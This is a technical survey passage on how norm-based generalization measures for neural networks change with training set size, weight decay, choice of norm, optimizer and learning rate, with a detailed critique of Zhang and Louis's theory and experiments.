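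The number of updates may also partly explain why the MNIST bounds rose with a batch size of 1 and fell with a batch size of 32. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that noisier updates are the cause, but a batch size of 1 also means 32 times as many updates per epoch, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### What dividing by the margin removes

In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every margin by c^L. A ratio of norm to margin therefore stays the same only if its numerator also scales as c^L. The table shows what happens when all the weights of a five-layer network grow by 10%, which raises the margins by 61%.

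| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Norm of all weights | rises 10% |
| Norm of all weights, divided by the margin | falls 32% |
| Fifth power of that norm, divided by the margin | none |
| Product of spectral norms | rises 61% |
| Product of spectral or Frobenius norms, divided by the margin | none |

Dividing the plain norm of a deep network by its margin overcorrects for weight growth, so the ratio seems to improve simply because training continued. No power of the margin exactly cancels the growth in distance from initialization, because the initial weights stay fixed while the trained weights grow.

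Lyu and Li proved that once a network has fitted its training data, a smoothed version of the margin divided by the L-th power of the norm never decreases if the steps are small enough. The corresponding factor in a bound therefore tends to fall with further training, but it can take a long time to level off. On MNIST, the normalized margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012 on the same data in a similar number of epochs, almost seven times as high.

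Dividing the norm by the margin does not remove the growth that comes from fitting more examples. For example, a linear predictor with a single weight and no constant term might be trained on two examples, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. A weight of 1 gives both examples a margin of 1. If we add a positive example at x = 0.1, a margin of at least 1 on all three examples requires a weight of 10. The ratio of the norm to the smallest margin rises tenfold, although the predicted class of every input stays the same.

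A percentile of the margins is less sensitive to such an example, but the MNIST bounds rose even with the median margin.

The stopping rule determines which of these effects a plot against n contains.

| Stopping rule | What stays the same | What still changes with n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | passes over each example | number of updates, margins |
| Fixed number of updates | length of training | passes over each example, how well the model fits |
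| Margin target | margin threshold in the bound | number of updates |

A margin target is the best of the three for comparing bounds, but using one doesn't separate the effect of additional examples on the norm from that of additional updates. Separating them would also require varying the number of updates at a fixed n. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) goes further by controlling the normalized margin through normalized data, a special loss function and a constraint on the weights, but its experiments keep n fixed.

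### Weight decay and language models

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖w‖² to the average training loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of all the weights. This puts a ceiling on the norm for any n. A network whose weights are all zero gives k classes equal scores, and its cross-entropy is ln k. If training ends with a lower penalized loss than that, the penalty alone must be below ln k, so

‖w‖ ≤ √(2 · ln k / λ).

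With ten classes and λ = 0.0005, the ceiling on the total norm is 96. Once the norm stops growing, a bound proportional to norm/√n falls with more data, but only with the uninformative slope of −1/2. The ceiling is also very loose for products of layer norms. If five layers contribute equally to a total norm of 96, each has a Frobenius norm of about 43, and their product is about 146 million. The product can therefore grow a lot with n before the total norm reaches its ceiling.

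There is little controlled evidence on classifiers. In AlexNet experiments on CIFAR-10 at a single training set size, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* found that different amounts of weight decay made no visible difference to the normalized margins. Nagarajan and Kolter say their negative results do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

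Weight decay has been found to slow norm growth in language models. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that decay partly limited the growth in the spread of the weights in a Llama model with about a billion weights. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained models of similar size on either 96 billion different tokens (pieces of text) or one billion tokens repeated 96 times. Removing weight decay raised the L2 norm in both cases. For standard models, which predict the next token, removing it severely worsened the validation loss when the data were repeated, which gave the models more opportunity to memorize, but did no harm when every token was new.

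A smaller raw norm does not necessarily mean a simpler function, though. When a normalization layer cancels the effect of the weights' scale, weight decay mainly changes how training proceeds. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes sudden spikes in the training loss to combining normalization with weight decay.

*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurements of how norms change with the amount of data. The researchers trained language models without weight decay and used each token only once, so exact fitting was not a factor and the training loss was a fair estimate of the loss on new text. The norm of the output layer generally grew with the number of updates and was larger at higher learning rates. But when they tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each amount of data, from 2 billion to 137 billion tokens,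 the best runs all ended with nearly the same norm, about 128.

The tuned settings may explain this. As the amount of data grew, the best batch size rose and the best learning rate fell, so 64 times as many tokens meant only about 10 times as many updates, at about a third of the learning rate. If the norm grows in proportion to the learning rate times the square root of the number of updates, in line with the trend in T5, the extra updates and the lower learning rate almost exactly cancel. This rough calculation fits the finding that a norm can stay constant while the training data grow 64-fold, even without weight decay.

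## Why two norms of the same solution can scale differently

When the number of examples n is smaller than the number of inputs d, infinitely many weight vectors can fit the training data exactly, and the shortest is only one of them. Training may favor a vector that is small in a norm other than Euclidean length, and a researcher may then measure that vector in yet another norm. How the measured value changes with n depends on both norms.

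The ℓr norm of a weight vector w is

‖w‖_r = (Σ |w_j|^r)^(1/r).

The ℓr norm of the weights is the sum of their absolute values when r = 1 and their ordinary Euclidean length when r = 2. If one weight is 1 and another 50,000 are 0.001 each, the ℓ1 norm is 51 and the ℓ2 norm is 1.02. Doubling the small weights raises the ℓ1 norm to 101 but the ℓ2 norm only to 1.10. The smaller r is, the more the norm reflects many tiny weights rather than a few large ones.

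Zhang and Louis (2025) derive growth rates for a family of norms in linear regression. They use the same Gaussian linear model as the calculation for the shortest exact fit, with inputs X, true weights w*, noise ξ of variance σ² and labels Y = Xw* + ξ. Only s of the true weights are nonzero. Training returns ŵ, the exact fit with the smallest ℓp norm, where 1 < p ≤ 2. Values of p near 1 favor solutions with a few large weights, while p = 2 favors weight spread over many coordinates. The growth rates are for the ℓr norms of ŵ, where 1 ≤ r ≤ p.

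### How signal and noise coordinates compete

The s coordinates with nonzero true weights carry the signal, and Zhang and Louis call them the "spike". The other d − s coordinates, the "bulk", are unrelated to the labels, but an exact fit still gives them nonzero weights. The comparison between the two groups has five steps and uses q = p/(p − 1), which is 2 for p = 2, 3 for p = 1.5 and 11 for p = 1.1.

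1. At the minimum, there is a vector z with one number per training example that determines all the weights. Let c_j be the inner product of z with the n training values of input j. Then ŵ_j has the sign of c_j and the size |c_j|^(q−1).
2. Zhang and Louis approximate z by t · Y, a multiple of the label vector. Each c_j is then proportional to the inner product of input j with the labels.
3. For a signal coordinate, this inner product is about n · w*_j, because the contributions of the examples add up. For a noise coordinate they mostly cancel, which leaves a random number of size τ√n, where τ² = ‖w*‖₂² + σ² is the variance of the labels.
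4. The q-th powers of these inner products add up to about n^q · W_q over the signal coordinates and (d − s) · m_q · τ^q · n^(q/2) over the noise coordinates. W_q is the sum of |w*_j|^q, and m_q is the average of |Z|^q for a standard Gaussian number Z.
5. The best multiple t satisfies t^(q−1) ≈ τ²n / (n^q · W_q + (d − s) · m_q · τ^q · n^(q/2)).

The signal sum grows faster with the training set size n than the noise sum does, and the two are equal at the transition size n*. The noise coordinates determine t when n is below n*, and the signal coordinates determine it when n is above n*.

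Putting t into the formula for the weights gives the norm of ŵ. Up to constant factors, it is the largest of three terms:

- signal: t^(q−1) · n^(q−1) · ‖w*‖^(q−1), with the norm of w* taken at (q − 1)r
- noise coordinates: (d − s)^(1/r) · (tτ√n)^(q−1)
- random fluctuations in the signal coordinates: s^max(1/r, (q−1)/2) · (tτ√n)^(q−1)

The choice of p matters so much because of the power q − 1. With 100 examples and a single true weight of 1, the inner product with the labels is about 100 for the signal coordinate and about 10 for a typical noise coordinate. The signal weight is therefore about 10 times a typical noise weight for p = 2, 10² times for p = 1.5, and 10¹⁰ times for p = 1.1.

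### A transition near 1,370 examples

Take p = 1.5, d = 50,000, noise of σ = 0.1 and one signal coordinate with weight 1. Then q = 3, W_q = 1 and τ² = 1.01. Setting the two sums equal, without the constant m_q, gives

n³ = 49,999 · 1.01^(3/2) · n^(3/2), so n^(3/2) ≈ 50,750 and n* ≈ 1,370.

Zhang and Louis describe a clear bend near the predicted size in their experiment with p = 1.5. The formula gives only the order of magnitude because it leaves out constants. One of these, m₃, is about 1.6, and including it changes the estimate to 1,870.

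The number of examples at which the transition occurs depends strongly on p. The same calculation gives about 7 for p = 1.1, because a solution that concentrates its weight can find a single signal coordinate from very few examples. For p = 1.9, the solution spreads its weight and the transition takes about 28,600 examples, which is more than half the number of inputs.

### The two regimes of the theorem

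The main theorem assumes that the number of inputs d grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Let ρ be the limit of (d − s)/n, the number of noise coordinates per example. The transition size is then about (ρτ^q/W_q)^(2/(q−2)).

Well below the transition, the norm ‖ŵ‖_r is, up to constants, the largest of

- ρ^(1/r − 1) · τ · n^(1/r − 1/2)
- ρ^(−1) · τ^(2−q) · ‖w*‖^(q−1) · n^(q/2 − 1), with the norm of w* again taken at (q − 1)r
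- ρ^(−1) · τ · s^max(1/r, (q−1)/2) · n^(−1/2)

Well above it, the result depends on whether r exceeds 2(p − 1):

- if r ≤ 2(p − 1), the norm grows as (τ^(q+1)/W_q) · n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1)))
- if r > 2(p − 1), it levels off at (τ²/W_q) · ‖w*‖^(q−1), with the same norm of w*

The threshold comes from two opposing trends in the noise coordinates. After the transition, each coordinate's weight shrinks as n^(−1/(2(p−1))), but the number of coordinates grows in proportion to n, which contributes a factor of n^(1/r) to the ℓr norm. When r is below 2(p − 1), the growth in number outweighs the shrinking weights, so the noise contribution grows with n. When r is above 2(p − 1), the noise contribution shrinks, leaving only the signal's.

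For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8. The ℓ1.1 norm of the solution should grow as n^0.35 and the ℓ1.5 norm as n^0.11, while the ℓ1.9 norm stays constant. All three are norms of the same weight vector, so they correspond to the same test error.

### What changes when the number of inputs is fixed

In the usual learning curve, n grows while the input dimension d stays fixed. The experiments follow this setup, with d = 50,000 and n rising to about 5,000. Zhang and Louis write that letting d grow in proportion to n is a convenience and that the exponents hold without it. Their three-term formula does not support this, because the 1/r in the exponent appears only when a multiple of n replaces d − s.

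With d fixed, the noise-coordinate term is

- τ · (d − s)^(1/r − 1) · √n before the transition
- (τ^(q+1)/W_q) · (d − s)^(1/r) · n^(−1/(2(p−1))) after it

For every r, the term first rises as √n and then falls. At p = 2, its first form matches the √n growth of the shortest exact fit. The table gives the formula's values for the example with p = 1.5, leaving out constants.

| n | Signal term | Noise term, r = 1.1 | Noise term, r = 1.5 |
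|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,370 | 0.51 | 7.0 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 | 3.3 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

In each row, the norm is roughly equal to the largest term. Between 1,370 and 5,000 examples, the ℓ1.1 norm falls by half while the ℓ1.5 norm rises by about three quarters. A researcher who tracked only one norm could conclude that more data makes the solution simpler or more complex, depending on which norm they chose.

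When d is fixed, the threshold 2(p − 1) instead determines which norms level off before n reaches d. After the transition, the noise term drops below the signal term at about n = τ² · d^(2(p−1)/r), which is less than d only if r is greater than about 2(p − 1). Norms with r above the threshold therefore settle at the signal level, some of them after a long decline, like the ℓ1.1 norm here, which settles at about 18,900 examples. Norms with r below the threshold keep falling as long as an exact fit is possible.

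The next table shows which part of the theorem the explicit experiments could test, with n up to about 5,000.

| p | Threshold 2(p − 1) | Transition at d = 50,000 | Values of r measured | Predicted after the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | about 7 | 1.1 | plateau |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | about 1,370 | 1.1, 1.5 | plateau |
| 1.9 | 1.8 | about 28,600 | 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 | growth for 1.1 and 1.5, plateau for 1.9 |

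Only the runs with p = 1.9 include norms below the threshold, and those runs end long before the transition, so they show only the initial √n growth. No experiment tests the growth that the theorem predicts after the transition.

The number of signal coordinates, s, provides another check. Zhang and Louis spread a signal of the same total length over 50 coordinates instead of one. Under the theorem for growing d, the transition scales in proportion to s, so it would occur at 50 times as many examples. For p = 1.5 that would be about 68,000, more than the number of inputs. With d fixed, the transition scales only as s^(1/3), which puts it at about 5,050. They found no clear bend below 5,000 and suggested that it lay just outside the range, which fits the fixed-d calculation.

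With 5,000 signal coordinates and p = 1.1, the test error rose and then fell as the amount of data grew, while the ℓ1.1 norm increased throughout. For p = 1.5 and 1.9, the norms also increased, but the test error fell over the whole range. Even in this simple model, then, the norm rose both when predictions improved and when they got worse.

### Label noise rules out a lasting plateau

The formula after the transition has a more serious problem when the labels contain noise. Every exact fit satisfies X(ŵ − w*) = ξ, because the difference from the true weights has to reproduce the noise. Taking the inner product of both sides with ξ gives

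‖ξ‖₂² = (Xᵀξ) · (ŵ − w*).

Hölder's inequality says that an inner product is at most the ℓr norm of one vector times the ℓr′ norm of the other, where 1/r + 1/r′ = 1. The d entries of Xᵀξ are random numbers of size σ√n, so their ℓr′ norm is about σ√n · (d · m_r′)^(1 − 1/r). The length of ξ is about σ√n. For any r above 1, it follows that

‖ŵ − w*‖_r ≥ σ√n / (d · m_r′)^(1 − 1/r), approximately.

This bound holds for every exact fit, regardless of which p was used to select it. The right-hand side grows as √n if d is fixed, and as n^(1/r − 1/2) if d grows in proportion to n. The second rate increases without limit for every r < 2. If w* is fixed, the norm of ŵ must eventually grow too, so the plateau in the theorem cannot last when σ > 0. The growth rate given for r ≤ 2(p − 1) is also too slow.

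The error seems to be in the step that compares z with t · Y. Zhang and Louis derive upper bounds of the same form for the lengths of both vectors and conclude that z is at most a constant times as long as t · Y. This does not follow from two upper bounds, but the conclusion still holds below the transition because the bound on t · Y is close to its actual length there. With clean labels, the inequality does not require growth, so a plateau is possible.

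In the example with p = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, the plateau can look convincing over the measured range. At n = 5,000, the inequality requires the ℓ1.1 distance from the true weights to be at least 1.27, which is still below the 3.3 in the table. At n = 20,000, it requires at least 2.55, but the formula gives a total norm of about 1. The noise coordinates first shrink as the model learns the signal, then grow as their main role becomes fitting the noise.

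This growth does little harm to predictions. For r = 2 the inequality becomes ‖ŵ − w*‖₂² ≥ σ²n/d, and with these inputs the left side is exactly the test error beyond the noise. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (2022) gives a lower bound of the same order, n/d, for all exact fits. At n = 5,000 the bound is 0.001, a tenth of the unavoidable error of 0.01. At the same n, the ℓ1.1 distance between the fitted and true weights must exceed 1, the norm of the true weights. *Fast Rates* also proves that when d grows faster than n², choosing p slightly above 1 makes the error fall at close to the best possible rate, and faster than with p = 1 or p = 2.

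Changing r does not fix the linear generalization bound either. A version of the bound for the ℓr norm multiplies that norm by the ℓr′ norm of a randomly signed sum of the inputs, which is about √n · (d · m_r′)^(1 − 1/r), and divides by n. If we insert the smallest possible distance from the true weights, every factor except σ cancels, so for every r the part of the bound that comes from fitting noise is at least about σ, however many examples there are.

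### Diagonal linear networks

Ordinary training does not explicitly minimize an ℓp norm. To see whether an implicit bias in training has the same effect, Zhang and Louis trained diagonal linear networks. In these networks the weight matrices are diagonal, so each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights, and the product of those weights is its effective weight. The network computes a linear function, but its effective weights change differently under gradient descent than the weights of a plain linear model. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the product of the other factors in its chain, so effective weights that start near zero grow slowly unless changing them would greatly reduce the loss.

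The scale α of the initial weights controls this preference. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains for a two-layer version, gradient descent selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm as α approaches zero, and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm as α goes to infinity. In between it minimizes a penalty that is not an ℓp norm at all:

Σ α² · ψ(w_j/α²), where ψ(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x · arcsinh(x/2).

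ψ(x) is close to x²/4 for small x, like a squared ℓ2 norm, and grows as x · ln x for large x, almost like an ℓ1 norm. A larger α makes the arguments of ψ smaller, which moves the penalty towards ℓ2.

Zhang and Louis convert the initial scale α into an effective p without using any data. They take vectors of length 1 with k equal nonzero entries, for which the sum of |w_j|^p is k^(1 − p/2). They compute the penalty for many values of k, fit its slope against k on a log-log plot, and choose the p for which 1 − p/2 equals that slope. Initial scales of 0.00102, 0.0664 and 0.229 correspond to p of about 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9.

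With these settings, the networks' norms resembled those of the explicit ℓp solutions. With one signal coordinate, the norms flattened early when the initial weights were small, and grew roughly as √n over the whole range when α = 0.229. With 50 signal coordinates, they flattened later. Zhang and Louis drew no theoretical curves on these plots because the theorem covers only an explicit p. The main comparison also varied the learning rate along with α, using 0.1 for the network with the smallest α and 0.001 for the other two.

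Zhang and Louis varied the learning rate for the smallest α and a single signal coordinate. With clean labels, the ℓ1.1 norm levelled off quickly at every learning rate. With label noise of σ = 0.1 or 0.5, higher learning rates made the norm rise steadily and moved the bend to larger n. At σ = 0.5, the norm grew over the whole range with a learning rate of 0.1, but with 0.001 it rose temporarily and then declined towards a plateau.

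The proposed explanation is that large steps and noisy gradients act like a temperature. The random movement they cause spreads weight over the noise coordinates, which raises the effective p and delays the transition.

At least part of the learning-rate effect may simply be that slow training stopped before the noise was fully fitted. By the inequality for exact fits, with σ = 0.5, d = 50,000 and n = 5,000, any exact fit must be at an ℓ1.1 distance of at least 6.4 from the true weights. The true weights have norm 1, so the norm of the fit must be at least 5.4. At a learning rate of 0.001, the plotted norm stays below 4 throughout, so if d was 50,000 here too, that network had not fitted its noisy labels exactly. Training every network to the same very small loss would distinguish this explanation from a change in the effective p.

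*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that the effective p also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights, not just on α. Its shape parameter is 0 when the initialization is balanced and approaches 1 or −1 as it becomes more unequal. The quantity that governs the change from ℓ1 to ℓ2 behavior is proportional to α(1 + shape²)/(1 − shape²), so a shape of 0.9 has the same effect on it as multiplying α by 9.5. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) reports that width has an effect too, since in regression a width of k is equivalent to multiplying the initial scale by √k.

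For classification, the same paper finds that the preference depends on how long training lasts. Even a network with a very large initialization reaches the ℓ1-like regime if trained indefinitely. Its effective p would then change during training, so two networks trained on different amounts of data could stop at different values of p.

### Choosing which norm to measure

Zhang and Louis advise matching the measured norm to the inductive bias of the training procedure. They recommend an r above 2(p − 1) for a measure that stays stable after the transition, and an r at or below that threshold for one that continues to reflect the amount of data. They also suggest measuring the norm at several values of r and fitting the predicted slopes to estimate the transition size and the threshold. They warn that reporting only the ℓ2 norm can hide a change of regime.

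It is sensible to measure several norms whatever the theorem's status, because a difference between their trends shows that weight is moving between a few large coordinates and many small ones. The rule for r is less secure because it relies on the regime after the transition, where label noise eventually makes every norm with r below 2 grow if d increases in proportion to n. If d is fixed, norms at or below the threshold first fall after the transition instead of growing. A norm that is stable gives a bound with a slope of −1/2, which is uninformative.

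Zhang and Louis limit their guarantees to independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, squared loss, exact fitting and p between 1 and 2. At p = 2, with d proportional to n, adding data causes no transition. They describe the conversion from α to p as a calibration rather than a theory, and it does not account for the learning rate. The theorem does not cover classification losses or nonlinear networks. For nonlinear networks, nobody knows the effective p, or whether a single number can describe which solutions training tends to find, so practitioners cannot yet use the rule to choose a norm.

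## How optimizer, learning rate and weight scale change the curve

In the linear model, a norm's trend depends on which exact fit training selects. In a deep network, that selection depends partly on the optimizer and the learning rate, which practitioners often choose for speed or convenience. In *Position* (October 2025), Zhang and Louis tested how much these choices matter. They argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter a measure's size or trend while hardly affecting the test error.

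### One network with three path-norm curves

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST. They used three training recipes, with the same data and architecture and no early stopping. One used SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one, and the other two used Adam at different learning rates. They plotted the ℓ2 path norm φ₂ divided by √n.

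| Optimizer and learning rate | Measure at small n | Trend as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls, then rises |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error declined slowly under all three recipes and differed little between them. Zhang (2025) includes the same experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, and puts the turning point for Adam at 0.01 near 20,000 images.

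The division by √n explains little of this. Over a 500-fold increase in n, it lowers a curve by a factor of √500, or about 22. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, the curve fell by a factor of about 10,000, so φ₂ itself must have fallen about 450-fold. On a log-log plot, the average slope is about −1 for φ₂ and −1.5 for φ₂/√n. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, the curve rose at the end, so φ₂ grew faster than √n there.

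The spectral-norm bounds on MNIST were misleading because they rose while the test error fell. A measure can also mislead by falling too fast. Someone who saw only the curve for Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 would greatly overestimate how much the extra data helped. If they saw only the curve for 0.01, they would conclude that going from 20,000 to 50,000 images made the network worse. Dividing by the margin did not solve the problem, since under SGD it lowered the curve by about a factor of ten but left it falling at a similar rate.

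The path norm is one of the strongest candidates, partly because rescaling ReLU units does not change it, so Zhang and Louis chose it for their main example. Their plots show the ℓ2 path norm, but the bound that Gonon and colleagues proved for networks such as ResNets contains the ℓ1 version. The experiment is therefore evidence against the ℓ2 path norm as a diagnostic, but it does not contradict the bound.

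### Frobenius, spectral and margin curves

The curves for the other norms also changed shape with the training recipe. The table lists several pairs of learning curves from the paper's appendix, and the networks in each pair reached similar accuracy. DenseNet-121 is a 121-layer network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

| Measure | Network and data | Comparison | Shapes of the two curves |
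|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance from initialization | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam at 0.001 and 0.01 | plateau then collapse; smooth decline |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | DenseNet-121, FashionMNIST | Adam and SGD at 0.01 | U-shape; nearly straight decline |
| Spectral distance from initialization | DenseNet-121, FashionMNIST | Adam at 0.001 and 0.01 | fall then sharp rise; no reversal |
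| Spectral measures | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST | Adam and SGD at 0.01 | fall then rise; steady decline |
| Inverse margin | fully connected, FashionMNIST | Adam and SGD at 0.01 | bump after about 1,000 images; steady decline |

The distances in this table are also divided by √n, so where they rise, the distance itself grew faster than √n. Nagarajan and Kolter had found slower growth on MNIST under plain SGD, where the distance from initialization grew roughly as n^0.4. Their exponent therefore doesn't apply to every optimizer, dataset and architecture.

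The last row matters for every measure that contains a margin. If the margins follow a different curve under each optimizer, dividing by them can add a bend that the norm did not have. Only the parameter count kept the same curve at both learning rates, because it does not depend on the trained weights.

### Drift after the network has fitted its data

Zhang and Louis also tracked ResNet-50 at each epoch of training on FashionMNIST. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the network first fitted every training image at epoch 27. Its path norm was about 500 at that point and slowly declined. With Adam at the same rate, the network needed 114 epochs. Its path norm climbed from about 0.01 to about 1 and was still rising after epoch 114. With Adam at 0.001, the path norm fell quickly at first, then rose moderately once the network had fitted its data. Test error stayed on a similar scale in all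 three runs.

Zhang's thesis gives different values for the two runs at 0.01. In the thesis, SGD stays near 300 before declining, and Adam rises from about 1 to more than 100. The directions of change and the epochs at which the runs reach an exact fit are the same in both sources, so the trends are better established than the values.

After the networks fit the training data exactly, Adam also kept increasing both Frobenius measures, the length of the weight vector and its distance from initialization, while they stayed nearly constant under SGD. The spectral-norm distance from initialization rose slightly under Adam and fell slightly under SGD.

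Zhang and Louis suggest that cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores up after the network has fitted its data, and that Adam amplifies this growth. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps shrink less than those of SGD when the gradients become small. But larger scores would also mean larger margins, and in their plots the inverse margin levelled off under both optimizers. Much of the growth in the weights may therefore have had no effect on the scores, which can happen in a ResNet because normalization layers cancel the scale of the weights before them.

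### Random labels and scrambled pixels

Zhang and Louis also used ResNet-50 to repeat a version of the random-label test that norms had passed in 2017. They merged the FashionMNIST classes into two and trained on 10,000 images, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones.

With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm rose gently with the share of random labels, as a measure of memorization should. At 0.001, it started high, fell by about two orders of magnitude as soon as there was some label noise, and then levelled off. The trend also reversed with the learning rate under SGD. At 0.001, the path norm fell steadily within a range of about 10,000 to 100,000, and at 0.1 it started near zero and rose. The training set size was constant, so the division by √n cannot have caused these reversals.

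In both cases, the smaller learning rate gave the high, falling curve. This may be because small steps leave the weights closer to their random starting values, so the path norm partly measures the initialization. Reporting the path norm of the untrained network next to each curve would help test this.

In another experiment, Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of 10,000 MNIST training images. Rearranging the pixels of every training and test image in the same way leaves the task unchanged for a fully connected network, whose architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it removes the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. Rearranging each image independently at random removes nearly all the useful information for both kinds of network. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, using the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy.

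| Pixels | SGD: test error | SGD: path norm | Adam: test error | Adam: path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 2,980 | 1.6% | 0.173 |
| Same rearrangement for all images | 6.0% | 3,375 | 4.6% | 0.016 |
| Independent rearrangements | 46.0% | 117 | 43.7% | 0.081 |

Under both optimizers, networks that had learned almost nothing had a lower path norm than those trained on the original images. For Adam on the original images, switching to the checkpoint with the best accuracy lowered the path norm from 0.173 to 0.022, while the test error changed only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

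The path norm did better in the fully connected network. It barely changed when all images were rearranged in the same way, but when each image was rearranged independently, it rose from 0.080 to 0.124 with SGD and from 0.173 to 5.736 with Adam. It therefore ranked the tasks correctly as long as the optimizer stayed the same. It still failed in comparisons between optimizers, because the SGD network that misclassified almost half the test images had a lower path norm than the Adam network that misclassified 3.4%.

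### Inflating the weights without changing the function

Networks trained with different optimizers never compute exactly the same function, so a measure might be right to distinguish them. Zhang and Louis therefore constructed a case in which the function stays the same. They used a scale-invariant network, meaning that multiplying all its trained weights by a positive number c does not change its output. Normalization layers can give a network this property.

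If the weights θ become c times as long, the loss L stays the same but its gradient becomes 1/c as large, because the same change in the loss is now spread over a distance c times as long. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ makes the update

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λη) · θₜ − η · ∇L(θₜ).

Now suppose we want a second run whose weights are kᵗ · θₜ after t steps, where k is slightly above 1. Multiplying the update by k^(t+1) and replacing the gradient with the one at the longer weights gives

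k^(t+1) · θₜ₊₁ = k(1 − λη) · (kᵗθₜ) − k^(2t+1) · η · ∇L(kᵗθₜ).

This is again a step of gradient descent with weight decay. Its learning rate, k^(2t+1) · η, grows exponentially, and its decay multiplies the weights by k(1 − λη) instead of 1 − λη. The two runs compute the same function at every step, although the weights of the second run keep growing relative to those of the first. The second run's weight decay is nonnegative as long as k(1 − λη) is at most 1.

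For example, let η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and k = 1.00005. After 200,000 steps, the weights in the second run are about 22,000 times as long as in the first, and its learning rate has grown by a factor of nearly 500 million, but both runs make the same predictions. Zhang and Louis proved the result for SGD with momentum and gave explicit formulas for the learning rate and weight decay at each step.

They tested the construction on MNIST using a fully connected network with normalization after each hidden layer. They froze the output layer so that all the trained weights were scale-invariant. As they increased the growth factor, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. The results were similar without weight decay, although the construction does not guarantee identical functions in that case, because each growth factor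 matches a baseline with a different amount of weight decay.

### How the path norm treats normalization layers

This experiment is decisive evidence against measures that use the raw length of the weights. Whether it also counts against the path norm depends on how one treats the normalization layers. Folding a batch normalization layer into the preceding weights cancels any change in their length, so a path norm computed from the folded weights could not have grown by many orders of magnitude in this way.

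The growth in the plots therefore suggests that Zhang and Louis did not fold the normalization into the weights in this experiment, or used a kind that fixed weights cannot replace. Their definition of the path norm does not mention normalization, but they refer for implementation details to Dziugaite and colleagues, who did fold batch normalization into the preceding convolutions.

The same uncertainty affects the ResNet-50 results, because ResNets normally contain batch normalization throughout. If the path norm there was computed from unfolded weights, part of its variation came from weight lengths that have no effect on the output. This probably does not explain all of the variation. Without weight decay, plain gradient steps lengthen scale-invariant weights, and larger steps lengthen them more, so a higher learning rate should give a higher path norm. In the label-noise experiment with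 SGD, it gave a lower one. Recomputing the curves with folded weights would show how much of the fragility comes from the path norm itself and how much from the way it was computed.

### A score for instability

The plots show selected training recipes. To quantify how unstable each measure is more generally, Zhang and Louis defined a score that compares networks with nearly equal test error. They compute it for a given architecture and dataset as follows.

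1. Find all pairs of trained networks whose test errors differ by at most a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point.
2. For each pair, take the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the measure. A difference of 0.69 means that one value is twice the other.
3. Take the median over all pairs. This is the spread.
4. Compute the same median separately for pairs trained with different settings and for pairs that differ only in their random seed. The first median minus the second, or zero if that is negative, is the excess spread.

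They applied this to ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Network-in-Network, a smaller convolutional network, each trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They combined seven learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 with two optimizers and two stopping rules, and trained each combination with eight seeds. This makes 224 runs for each of the six pairs of architecture and dataset. The table gives the median over the six pairs at a tolerance of 1 percentage point.

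| Measure | Spread | Excess spread | Typical factor between two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 1.102 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 1.18 | 2.9 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | 1.405 | 1.612 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | 73.8 | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

The last column shows the spread as a ratio. The excess can be larger than the spread because the spread also includes pairs that differ only in seed, which tend to have similar values.

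The product of spectral norms is so unstable mainly because differences between networks multiply across layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, two networks typically differ by a factor of about 2.5 per layer, which becomes about 10²³ over the more than 50 layers. When Zhang and Louis used the geometric mean of the layers' norms instead of the product, the median spread was 0.857, about the same as for the parameter norm.

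The path norm looks much better here than in the learning curves. Two networks with nearly equal test error typically differed in path norm by a factor of about three, rather than the several orders of magnitude seen in the curves. Both results can hold because the score is a median, which a minority of extreme pairs does not affect, but the curves are not typical. The factor also depends on the architecture, and was 1.3 for Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 compared with 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST.

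Widening the tolerance to 5 percentage points raised the factor for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST to about 51. The path norm therefore varied most between networks whose test errors really differed. The score doesn't measure whether the norm varied in the right direction.

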